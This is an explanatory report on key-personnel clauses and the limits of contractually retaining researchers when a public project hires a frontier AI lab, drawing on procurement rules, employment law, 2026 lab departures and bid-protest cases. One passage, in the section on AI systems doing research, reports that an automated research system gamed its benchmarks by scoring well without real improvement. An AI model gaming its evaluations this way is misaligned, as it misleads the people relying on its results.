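# Key-personnel clauses and the limits of retaining individual AI researchers by contract

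## Whom does a public project have a contract with when it hires an AI lab?

A key-personnel clause in a contract lists certain individuals as essential to the work and restricts the contractor's freedom to remove or replace them. Governments use such clauses when they are buying expertise more than goods. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds the country's national laboratories, requires its officials to insert the clause wherever success depends largely on what specific people know (Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation, *915.408-70 Key personnel clause*).

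Frontier AI development, the building of the most capable general-purpose models, may be work of that sort. Private companies do much of it. A government or group of governments that wanted to pay for and direct such development (a public project) could build a new laboratory or hire a company that already has one (a contractor lab). Hiring is faster, but it leaves the project dependent on researchers who work for somebody else.

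In a hypothetical case, a public project hires an AI lab in San Francisco for three years. It reimburses the lab's costs and pays an additional fee of $50 million a year, or $150 million over the full term. The contract names twelve of the lab's researchers as key persons.

### Three parties, two contracts

The project has a contract with the lab, and the lab has employment contracts with the twelve researchers. The project normally has no contract with the researchers themselves. Under the principle lawyers call privity, a contract creates duties only for those who agreed to it, so naming a researcher in an appendix does not make that researcher a party to it.

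Existing clauses follow this pattern. In Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, the agreement under which a company runs the DOE's particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, the key-personnel clause puts every duty on the contractor and none on the people it lists. So if one of the twelve in San Francisco resigns, the project may have a complaint against the lab. It ordinarily has none against the researcher. (Researchers who need a security clearance do sign something with the US government, but that agreement covers secrets. It contains no promise to stay.)

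On the government's side, the contracting officer has authority over the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), part of the rulebook for most US federal purchasing, gives contracting officers the power to enter into, administer and terminate contracts, but they can bind the government only within their written delegation. A program director who informally tells the lab that it may replace one researcher with another has probably not changed the contract. The contracting officer can reject a proposed replacement or terminate the contract, but cannot order a researcher to come to work. A project run jointly by several governments would need an equivalent officer, and the governments would first have to agree on whose purchasing law that officer would apply.

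The US government is rewriting its procurement rules. According to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, agencies have adopted revised text part by part through deviations from the old rules, and on June 23, 2026 the government proposed formal revisions to 20 parts, with more to follow. Anyone drafting a contract would have to check the wording in force when they draft it.

### What the project pays for

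A project can threaten to withhold only what it pays, so the form of payment matters. A fixed-price contract suits frontier research badly, since nobody can say in advance how many training runs will fail before one succeeds. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026) allows cost-reimbursement contracts, but only when an agency cannot define its requirements, or estimate the costs, well enough for a fixed price. The government then pays the contractor's allowable costs, meaning the costs it has agreed to reimburse, up to a ceiling. Above the ceiling, the contractor spends at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves more.

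The government pays the contractor a fee, which is its profit, on top of its costs. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the most common version for research of unknown extent, the parties negotiate the fee at the start and it does not change with spending. Suppose the San Francisco lab's fee is $50 million for the year. If its allowable costs are $400 million, it receives $450 million. If they reach $420 million and the officer has approved the higher ceiling, it receives $470 million. The contractor therefore has little reason to economize, which is the arrangement's known weakness. Two variants tie the fee to results. An incentive fee rises or falls by a formula that compares actual with target costs, and an award fee includes a portion that depends on the government's judgment of the work.

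The twelve researchers' salaries are costs, so to the extent that those costs are allowable, the project is already paying the researchers through the lab without being their employer. The lab's own stake in the contract is mostly the fee. Divided evenly among twelve people, $50 million comes to a little over $4 million per person per year. This is only a crude measure of what the lab has to lose, since no contract has to price people equally.

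Cost reimbursement does not by itself secure specific people either. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract can take a completion form, in which the contractor owes a specified end product, or a term form, in which it owes a specified level of effort over a stated period. Under the term form, the lab is paid its fee if it states that it has put in the agreed effort and the government finds its performance satisfactory. Because effort is measured by quantity, the lab could supply it with other competent staff while its best people worked on something else, and the project would have to argue about quality after the fact. Naming people in the contract is meant to prevent this.

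The regulation bars cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. A ministry that only buys access to a lab's existing chatbot pays a price like any other customer, and an ordinary sale gives it no say over who works at the lab.

### What the researcher has promised the lab

Usually the researcher has not promised to stay. Employment in California is at will by default. Under California Labor Code *Section 2922* (2024), employment with no specified term may end "at the will of either party on notice to the other." In practice, announcing the decision can be enough notice. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* explains to employers that, without an agreement to the contrary, either side may end the relationship at any time, with or without notice.

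CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, also warns employers not to rely too heavily on the rule, because a dismissed worker can still sue for discrimination, harassment or retaliation. These limits protect the employee, so a researcher is freer to leave than a lab is to dismiss them.

The lab has committed itself to the project for three years, but each of the twelve researchers, on ordinary terms, can quit at any time. The lab and a researcher could instead agree on a specified term, which the Labor Code defines as anything longer than a month, and match it to the project's three years. However, the law on whether a court would hold the researcher to that term is less helpful to the project than one might expect.

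### The nearest existing model

Governments have hired outside organizations to do secret, difficult, urgent science before. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project asked the University of California to run what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the managers and staff. This arrangement is called a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) records that all three US nuclear weapons laboratories have always operated this way. Many of the government's other research centers do too, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* treats such centers as a special type of the same model.

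The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces these contracts to the Manhattan Project and describes them as designed to recruit leading scientific and technical talent. The government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and the Battelle Memorial Institute has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965. When the office listed its contractors some years ago, it had never reopened either contract to competition.

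The model solves a version of the retention problem, more through government ownership than through any contract clause. An older Office of Science list names Fermi Research Alliance as Fermilab's operator, and the current contract is with a different company, FFDG, but the accelerators stayed in place. When the government owns the site and the machines, it can dismiss the operator, and the next one can offer the existing staff the same jobs in the same offices.

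A management and operating contract does not fit a frontier AI lab. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.601 Definition* limits these contracts to establishments that the government owns or controls and that are wholly or mainly devoted to an agency's major programs. The San Francisco lab belongs to its shareholders, has other customers, and holds the models, the code and the computing contracts. If the project dismisses the lab, the government has no laboratory for a new operator to take over, and the twelve researchers still work for the dismissed company.

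### How governments deal with frontier labs in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no joint international project to build frontier AI is in operation. Governments deal with the labs one company at a time, often about testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, later renegotiated them, and then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The newer agreements, dated 5 May 2026, provide for joint work on AI security and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), let the government evaluate models before and after release. They give the government access to models, which falls far short of directing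 a lab's research.

The public side of these arrangements is weak. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the center, since renamed, has no permanent leader and is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The $10 million is a fifth of the fee in the invented contract. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. That month, President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact.

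In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them, on the ground that the companies are American. A multinational project that hired a San Francisco lab could expect the same demand.

Two European ventures come closer to a joint project. In October, CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva, signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, noted that the two disclosed no budget. CERN, which many states own, is turning to one private lab, but for a specialized scientific tool.

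The other venture is larger and only days old. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned non-profit research lab. The French presidency's announcement, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), lists more than €1 billion for the first phase and a commitment of €800 million over five years from private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD. Participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year, roughly what 11,400 GPUs provide running continuously. The lab's legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. The initiative plans to build its own lab, whereas the San Francisco project hires one. If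 the initiative employs its researchers directly, there will be no contractor between them and so no need for a key-personnel clause, though the researchers could still resign.

### Four things "retaining" a researcher can mean

Suppose one of the twelve leads the training of the lab's largest models, and the project wants to retain that person. It could want any of four things, and it could easily get one without the others.

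A public project could want the lab to keep a particular researcher on the project. The lab breaks this commitment if it moves the researcher to its own commercial model, which contract language calls diversion. The project then loses the researcher even though their employer hasn't changed. The project could also want the researcher to stay at the lab, but that is the researcher's decision, and they can resign. It could want the researcher not to join a rival, but a researcher who quits to teach would meet that condition and still be of no use to the project. Or it could want the researcher to work willingly and well, which a resentful researcher won't do even if they stay on the project and are paid.

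The four conditions are nested. Someone who works willingly on the project is on the project, someone on the project is still at the lab, and someone still at the lab is not at a rival. The reverse does not hold, so a legal tool that keeps a person away from rivals secures only the least demanding condition.

| What the project wants | Who can frustrate it | Tools that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
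| The person does not join a rival | The researcher and the rival | Noncompetes (promises not to work for a competitor), where the law enforces them; state controls on movement |
| The person stays with the lab | The researcher, or the lab by dismissal | Pay, shares that the employee earns over time, terms that make leaving early expensive |
| The lab keeps the person on the project | The lab; the researcher by resigning | The key-personnel clause, against the lab only |
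| The person works willingly and well | The researcher | No legal tool directly; the terms and purpose of the work |

Which row matters depends on why the project wants the person. The first row can be enough for a government that mainly fears its know-how reaching a foreign competitor, because that aim is met even if the researcher stops working altogether. A government that needs a model built within three years needs the last row, where the law helps least.

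## How much does a frontier AI lab depend on particular researchers?

A list of twelve key persons is worth negotiating only if the lab would do noticeably worse without them. In the summer of 2026, six of Google's best-known AI people left within seven weeks. Shares in its parent, Alphabet, fell sharply both times news of the departures came out, as if investors expected Google to do worse without them. Yet by the end of October, Google had the top-ranked model on an independent index.

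### The Google departures

Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced on June 18 that he was joining OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had brought him back in 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, recalls that people at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used to brag that no one ever left.

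On Monday, June 22, Alphabet's shares fell as much as 7%, according to Quartz, and closed down 5.08%. Herald Business put the loss in market value at $225 billion, the company's largest ever in a single day.

Four more people left Google on August 5. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat had built much of the computing infrastructure Google still runs on, and Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had co-written an influential 2014 paper with Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. Cai reported for Reuters in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that the four were founding a startup called Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini's development together until recently, and Google had now lost all three. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower.

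### Why the share price is a poor measure

Shares in several other large technology firms fell along with Alphabet's on June 22, according to WDBO's *US stocks drift after oil prices ease and Big Tech stocks fall* (2026) and Couto's *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (2026). For August 5, Newsday (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) listed smaller falls at other firms.

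| Change at the close | June 22 | August 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | −5.08% | −4.05% |
| Amazon | −4.7% | −1.7% |
| Microsoft | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.3% | −0.8% |

If Alphabet had fallen in June only as much as Amazon and Microsoft did on average, it would have lost about 4%. It lost a little over one percentage point more than that, or roughly $50 billion, which could reflect anything specific to Google. Compared with the Nasdaq composite, the gap is almost four points. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a normal decline for that day, so it can't be used to determine the value of two researchers.

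The June price also reflected several days of news. Jumper's announcement came on Friday, when markets were closed, and trading resumed on Monday after a three-day weekend, as KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/22/2026* (2026) noted. On Sunday, the Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was increasingly a commodity and argued that customers should rely less on the dominant providers. Quartz listed the interview among the causes of Monday's selling.

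The August fall stands out more, since Amazon and Microsoft both lost less than 2%. But Alphabet announced the same day that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over the lab. The flagship Gemini model had also missed a planned June launch. Investors who sold that afternoon could have been reacting to any of this.

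Even a clean measurement would capture what investors infer from a departure rather than the researchers' work. When a senior scientist leaves for a competitor, investors learn that someone with inside knowledge prefers the competitor's prospects, and they may mark the company down for weaknesses it already had. Google had visible weaknesses before the June departures. According to Kahn, its top models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and its releases were coming more slowly than Anthropic's.

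Analysts disagreed about how much the researchers mattered. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told reporters that the two exits raised concern that Google was losing the contest for talent. Morningstar's *Alphabet* kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share because the company still had its own chips, data centers, cloud business, Search and YouTube. On that view, a frontier lab is mostly equipment and distribution, which researchers can't take with them. This fits Google better than a small lab that rents its computers.

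### The models that came next

After the August departures, Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, predicted that the loss would hurt Google for some time and that getting "innovation and execution back online" would be hard. Eight weeks later, Google began releasing Gemini 4.

Artificial Analysis independently tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. On September 30, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a score of 53, equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed a successor first on a revised version of the index, nine points ahead of Argon. Carbon led on four of the index's nine tests, but not in coding or office-style knowledge work, and only selected users had access at launch.

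Google soon lost first place. On November 18, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, Google's next model, third, one point above Carbon but behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

All three of Gemini's technical leaders had gone by August 5, and twelve weeks later a Gemini model was first in the rankings. This is fairly strong evidence that a large lab can keep working after losing a handful of leaders. It is weaker evidence that the leaders made no difference, because nobody knows what Google would have released had they stayed. Carbon might have come out in July, or been better at coding.

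OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. Dario Amodei, once a vice president of research there, left and founded Anthropic. Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, left to found Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI still had one of the two models ahead of Neon in November. The other was Anthropic's, so the departures hurt OpenAI by creating a competitor, but they did not stop it from building models.

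### How long the damage might take to appear

Researchers do much of their work on a model long before anyone outside the lab sees it. In the memo announcing his change of role on August 5, Hassabis already praised an unreleased upgrade called Gemini 4. The people who left that day had presumably shaped it. The autumn models may therefore reflect the old team's ability much more than the new team's.

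Google's release schedule allows a rough estimate of the delay. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, a little over ten months later. If the next generation takes as long, it will arrive around August 2027, and it will be the first that Google has built mostly without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals. Its performance will give some evidence of how much they contributed to Gemini, but their effect will be hard to isolate because Google will also have hired other people and bought more computing power.

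The loss of talent may already have done some damage before the summer. Wan (万, 2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神"看不上"大厂*, a Chinese-language article on why star researchers leave big companies, cited an Axios report that low morale and the loss of talent were partly to blame for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June. This evidence is second-hand, and cause and effect are hard to separate because repeated delays also give a lab's best people a reason to leave.

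The effect of Shazeer's earlier exit is also hard to isolate. He helped build Google's chatbot LaMDA in 2021 and left in frustration when the company was slow to turn it into a product. Google's weakness became obvious only in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The departure could have taken about a year to hurt Google, but it could just as easily be that Google would have lost its lead even if Shazeer had stayed, because of the same caution that drove him out.

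The delay makes the timing of a departure important for the San Francisco project. If the lab's training lead resigns in the third month, the loss may affect two or three generations of the project's models, but if the lead resigns in the thirtieth month, the contracted work may be finished before anyone notices a difference.

### DeepSeek and the stability of a team

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for giving away strong models, is much smaller than Google and so a better test of whether a lab can survive without particular people. It also publishes unusual evidence about who has left. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the model the lab released in April, puts an asterisk beside the name of each contributor who had left.

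KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counted ten names marked with asterisks as having left, out of nearly 300, or a little over 3%. That share is small, but at least five key researchers had left since the second half of 2025, for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai. Between them they had worked on base models, reasoning, text recognition and multimodal systems. Wan identified one as a core author of DeepSeek's first language model and another as a main author of R1, the reasoning model that made the lab famous.

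The departures continued. The author list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li et al., September 2026) has an asterisk, indicating departure, next to the names of at least two people whom the V4 report listed as current staff.

DeepSeek kept releasing models despite the departures. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged V4 the best of the Chinese open models at its release, though still behind the closed American ones. DeepSeek's own researchers put the gap at three to six months, and ChinaTalk thought it felt larger. DeepSeek also has less computing power than its American rivals, so the departures should not be blamed for the whole gap, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each contributed.

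The size of the workforce may be less informative than the size of its core. Researchers at the Hoover Institution who tracked the authors of DeepSeek's papers found that the pool grew from 223 to 356 in a year. A group of 31 people appeared on all seven of the papers studied, and that core held steady in size. A lab can apparently lose well-known individuals, and add more than a hundred new people, while a few dozen carry the work from one model to the next. (Authorship is an imperfect record of this. DeepSeek credits people after they leave, so a name on a paper doesn't prove that its owner is still there.)

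DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly considers this continuity most important. In remarks that Wan quoted, Liang said that money and other resources were easy to obtain, and that the team's stability was the one interest the company could not compromise on. He called instability perhaps its only serious challenge and said he was certain that DeepSeek would reach artificial general intelligence if the team stayed together.

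These remarks call for caution because they probably come from a purported transcript of a four-hour investor meeting, and the copy on Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Liang would also have been raising money at the time, partly to keep staff. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, had reported in April that DeepSeek was seeking investment for that reason and was not short of cash. He would therefore have had a motive to stress how badly the company needed to retain people. Still, Liang's reported worry is about the team as a whole rather than the loss of any one star.

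### What happens to colleagues when a researcher dies

Cases like Google and DeepSeek can't establish how much a lab depends on particular researchers, because people usually leave for reasons that also affect the lab. Economists have avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths, which occur whether or not the researcher's team was in decline. A later fall in the colleagues' output is therefore more plausibly an effect of the loss.

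*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined what happened to the coauthors of 112 eminent academic life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly, compared with coauthors of similar scientists who lived. After the death, the surviving coauthors' publication rate, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The drop was largest for coauthors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's own, while working in the same building mattered much less. The economists concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

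Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more typical researchers, in industry as well as universities. They linked US tax records to patents for 1996 to 2012 and compared the co-inventors of people who died early with the co-inventors of similar inventors who survived. The losses built up gradually after a death. By the eighth year, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

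Jaravel and colleagues favored the explanation that people who work together for a long time develop a skill at working with each other that is useless with anybody else. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The economists also ruled out the death's disruption to the employer as the main cause.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), found a benefit to set against these losses. After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Some leaders evidently hold a field to their own approach. Whether any AI lab has such a leader is a matter of opinion, but a departure can free a team to try other approaches as well as weaken it.

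### From scientists to AI teams

Suppose the San Francisco lab's training lead works closely with 30 people. If each person's output fell by 8% without the lead, the lab would lose the equivalent of 2.4 people's work, plus the lead's own. This counts some work twice, since joint work is included in both figures. The 15% fall found for co-inventors would be equivalent to losing 4.5 people, but only after eight years, which is more than twice the length of the contract. Either loss would hurt a lab with several hundred researchers but wouldn't cripple it.

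Averages over thousands of papers and patents treat research as a sum of separate contributions, but contributions to a frontier model depend on one another. If one biologist has a bad year, the others still publish, whereas if the person who decides how to configure a large training run gets it wrong, everybody else's work for those months may go into a poor model. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much a lab depends on that person. The case for naming a key person is strongest where one person's mistakes would affect everyone's work and no deputy has done the job before.

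Resignation also differs from death in that the person leaving can hand over notes and perhaps answer a question a month later, so the lab loses less than the studies imply. But someone who resigns can also take the lab's knowledge to a competitor or persuade others to follow. Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le left together, so they took whatever they had learned about working with each other to a new company. If Jaravel and colleagues are right about where the value lies, four close collaborators leaving as a group should be a greater concern for the San Francisco project than four people leaving from separate teams.

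Key-personnel clauses assume that a lab depends on particular researchers, which is only partly true. A large lab can lose famous people and keep producing leading models, at least for a few months. The more plausible danger is a slow decline after losing a group that works closely together, though the evidence for this comes mostly from fields other than AI.

### Could AI systems do the missing person's work?

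If AI systems could replace a departed researcher, the project would have much less reason to care who stayed. They can already do part of the job. Kahn described results from a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, whose system proposed ideas for improving other AI systems, designed and ran the experiments, and kept what worked, all by itself. It reached the best results to date on three benchmarks, including an 18% improvement in processing time across 235 tasks involving low-level code run on AI chips.

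Those benchmarks had goals that were easy to state and quick to measure. Recursive's researchers said their system was best suited to such problems. The system also tended to find ways to score well without improving anything, and the researchers had to change their measurements to prevent this.

Kahn also quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of public benefit, who thought the most important question was whether anyone could repeat such results when goals are vaguer, progress is harder to measure and tests take longer.

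Much of a senior researcher's work consists of tasks like choosing a promising idea when nobody knows the answer, or noticing when a result is suspiciously good. Recursive's benchmarks did not test whether an AI system could do this work. The cheating even added to it, because someone had to recognize that the scores were misleading.

But those results date from June, and models have improved quickly since. Carbon, for example, beat Argon by nine points after only four weeks. Over a three-year contract, the San Francisco lab will probably hand more of its experiments to AI systems. It may then need fewer researchers but rely more on the few who choose the problems and check the results, until AI systems can do that too. The project would be unwise to assume that the twelve people it names at signing will still matter most in the third year.

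## What does a key-personnel clause require of the contractor?

The DOE's standard key-personnel clause is less than a page long. The two sides can amend its list at any time by agreement, so if different researchers matter most by the third year, the San Francisco project can update its twelve names if the lab consents.

Under the June 2026 wording in the Department of Energy's *Part 915—Contracting by Negotiation*, a contractor must notify the contracting officer, justify the change, supply the résumé of any proposed substitute, and get the officer's written approval before "removing, replacing, or diverting" a key person. The earlier text, *952.215-70 Key personnel* (2024), required notice "reasonably in advance." The new wording lets the officer set a minimum number of days, which leaves less to argue about.

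The contractor can act without approval only when it removes or suspends a key person to maintain acceptable standards of competency, conduct and integrity. It may do so immediately, but must tell the officer no later than the moment it acts. For example, if the lab catches one of the twelve copying the project's model to a private computer, it can lock that person out the same afternoon. A lab could abuse this exception by describing an ordinary transfer as a competency problem, but that would be hard to defend if the researcher was leading its commercial team a week later.

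### Posts or people

DOE's clause ends with a blank list for the contracting officer to fill in by position or title, with program manager, laboratory director and project manager given as examples. Such a list suits a national laboratory, where the department mostly wants a say in who runs the laboratory. It is less suitable for an AI project, because the researchers the project most needs may rank well below the top managers.

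The clause also allows key personnel to be listed elsewhere in the contract, so the project could name its twelve people there. It would help to state how much time each person must spend on the project, because DOE's text does not define "diverting". A lab that moved its training lead to other work for two days a week could argue that it had diverted nobody.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, covers part-time absence in its clause *2052.215-70 Key personnel* (1993). The clause applies if a key person is likely to put in substantially less effort than the contractor's proposal indicated, or becomes unavailable "for whatever reason" for more than 30 work days in a row. In either case, the contractor must immediately notify the contracting officer and, subject to the officer's agreement, promptly supply a replacement of "at least substantially equal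 ability and qualifications."

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clause, *Section 1552.237-72* of the Code of Federal Regulations (1984), also bars substitutions during the first 90 days unless illness, death or termination of employment makes one necessary. This stops a firm from winning a contract with a famous team and immediately moving that team to its next bid. But 90 days is only about 8% of a three-year contract, and on a natural reading, the exception for termination of employment includes resignation.

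The Department of Transportation's *1252.237-73 Key Personnel* (2022) uses the same three verbs as DOE's clause. It also requires the contractor to give the contracting officer enough information to evaluate how a personnel change might affect the contract. For a research team, evaluating that effect is more useful than checking whether the replacement's résumé matches the original researcher's.

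| | When the contractor must act | Standard for the substitute | Officer's deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Energy | Before it removes, replaces or diverts a key person | None stated; résumé required | None |
| NRC | As soon as it expects a long absence or a substantial drop in effort | At least substantially equal ability and qualifications | "Promptly" |
| EPA | In the first 90 days, within 15 days after a permitted cause arises; later, at least 15 days before a permanent substitution | Comparable qualifications | 15 days after receiving complete information |

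### If the lab wants to move the researcher

Suppose that in the eighth month the lab wants to move its training lead to its next commercial model. The contracting officer has set the notice period in the DOE clause at 30 days, so the lab writes at least 30 days before the planned move, explaining why it wants the change and enclosing a deputy's résumé.

The officer probably can't judge a machine-learning résumé alone, so they ask the project's technical staff for advice. The staff might ask how many large training runs the deputy has led, or whether the lead could stay until the current run ends. The officer then refuses the move or approves it, perhaps from a later date. The lab has to keep the lead on the project until it has written approval.

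The officer's approval has real force when the lab wants to divert the lead to other work. As the lead's employer, the lab decides what the lead works on, so it can obey a refusal. If it diverts the lead anyway, it breaches the contract.

DOE's clause sets no deadline for the contracting officer's answer and no standard for the decision, so a slow officer could hold up a sensible reorganization for months. A lab would probably ask for a deadline like the EPA's 15 days. Refusing a transfer is also risky if the project lead asked for it, because a researcher who wanted the commercial job can resign. The project would then lose someone who, after a transfer, would at least have been nearby to answer questions.

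### If the researcher resigns

Now suppose the lead gives two weeks' notice and leaves for a rival. The lab has not removed or diverted anyone, so under DOE's wording the officer has no departure to approve. The lab needs approval when it proposes a replacement. The officer can accept the deputy or reject the deputy and wait for another candidate, but a rejection leaves the post empty for longer and does not bring the lead back.

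The NRC's wording covers resignations more clearly, because "for whatever reason" includes them. The lab would have to report the loss at once and find a replacement of roughly equal ability. But this duty still falls on the lab, which may be unable to fulfill it if only a few people have ever led a training run of that size and all of them already have jobs. The NRC's clause lets the officer reduce the fee or end the contract in some circumstances, but neither step would bring the researcher back.

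An ordinary substitution can go through quickly, as Judge Loren Smith's (2023) ruling in *KPMG LLP v. The United States* shows. On January 27, 2022, the accounting firm KPMG learned that it had won a contract to provide financial support to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites. The next day, one of its four key persons, a senior financial consultant, left the KPMG subcontractor that employed him. On Friday, February 4, KPMG proposed a replacement, sent his résumé, and assured the NRO that he met or exceeded the consultant's qualifications. The NRO approved him the following Tuesday.

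A résumé may not show a training lead's qualifications as well as it shows an accountant's. The officer could check that the deputy had worked on large training runs, but not whether the deputy would notice a suspiciously good result. And if the studies of inventors' deaths are a guide, even a newcomer with an identical résumé would be worth less to the team at first.

### Naming people to win the contract

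The NRO's approval did not save KPMG's contract, because a losing bidder objected to what had happened before the award. US government agencies often ask bidders to name key people, and then score those people. Months can pass before the agency picks a winner. The Court of Federal Claims held in *Golden IT* (2022) that a clause on substitutions applies only after award, so it does not cover that wait.

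A losing bidder can file a complaint, called a bid protest, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims. GAO, an agency of Congress, makes recommendations, while the court can overturn an award. Both will act against a "bait and switch," in which a company wins by offering people it does not expect to supply. The court has described a 1978 case in which Computer Sciences Corporation gave NASA an inaccurate account of how it had surveyed a rival's employees about joining it. GAO recommended that NASA exclude the company.

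In 1992 a federal appeals court held that a competition had been tainted because the winner misrepresented its staff and then, with the agency's help, made "massive" substitutions after the award. A contracting officer who lets a lab replace most of its twelve people in the first month should therefore consider both the quality of the replacements and whether the lab ever expected to supply the original team. If it did not, a rival could challenge the award.

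An honest bidder can also lose a key person while it waits for a decision. GAO holds that a bidder who knows that a key person has become unavailable must tell the agency, even after submitting its final proposal. The agency can then either evaluate the proposal without that person or reopen talks and let the bidders revise their proposals.

GAO applied this rule in *Sehlke Consulting, LLC* (2022). The NRO had asked bidders for four key persons, with a résumé and a letter of commitment for each. It chose KPMG at about $35.1 million over Sehlke at $33.6 million, and the selecting official justified the higher price by citing KPMG's "exceptional" key personnel. But one of them, Mr. H, had resigned on January 11, two weeks before the decision. KPMG had reported this on January 18 to the NRO official who chaired the panel evaluating the bidders' staff.

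The NRO argued that Mr. H was still an employee on the day it chose KPMG. GAO said the relevant date was February 1, when the work was due to start, and everyone knew he would be gone by then. It upheld Sehlke's protest. The NRO then evaluated KPMG's proposal without Mr. H, found that it lacked a required key person, and eliminated it. The contract went to Deloitte, which Mr. H had since joined.

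After the award, the resignation took two working days to resolve as a matter of contract administration, and the NRO approved a substitute. KPMG still lost the $35 million contract because the same resignation was also a defect in its bid.

### The court's disagreement with GAO

KPMG sued, and in July 2023 Smith ruled that GAO's recommendation was irrational and that the NRO's decision to follow it was arbitrary. The court had previously treated key people as unavailable only after they left. Mr. H was still employed on the day of the award, and KPMG and its subcontractor were trying to persuade him to stay. People who resign sometimes do stay, and one KPMG employee had withdrawn a resignation on what would have been the last day.

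The facts support GAO's position. Mr. H had announced that he was leaving for another firm, and he left on schedule. KPMG told the NRO that it would have "options" on him if it won, but GAO found nothing in KPMG's own account to support this.

Smith's argument about incentives is stronger. The NRO's request for proposals did not require KPMG to report the resignation, but KPMG reported it anyway and lost the contract as a result. A company that saw this happen would learn not to report resignations voluntarily.

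In *Golden IT*, seventeen months earlier, another judge of the same court had attacked GAO's rule more broadly. Spatial Front's quote to the Census Bureau named an employee, Mr. JH, who left within about two weeks. A losing bidder argued that Spatial Front should have told the bureau. The judge found no statute, regulation or binding precedent requiring such updates, and called the rule unfair. Under the Court of Federal Claims' approach, a bidder needs a reasonable basis for naming someone when it submits its proposal. If Spatial Front had known when it submitted its quote that Mr. JH was leaving for good, it would probably have lost.

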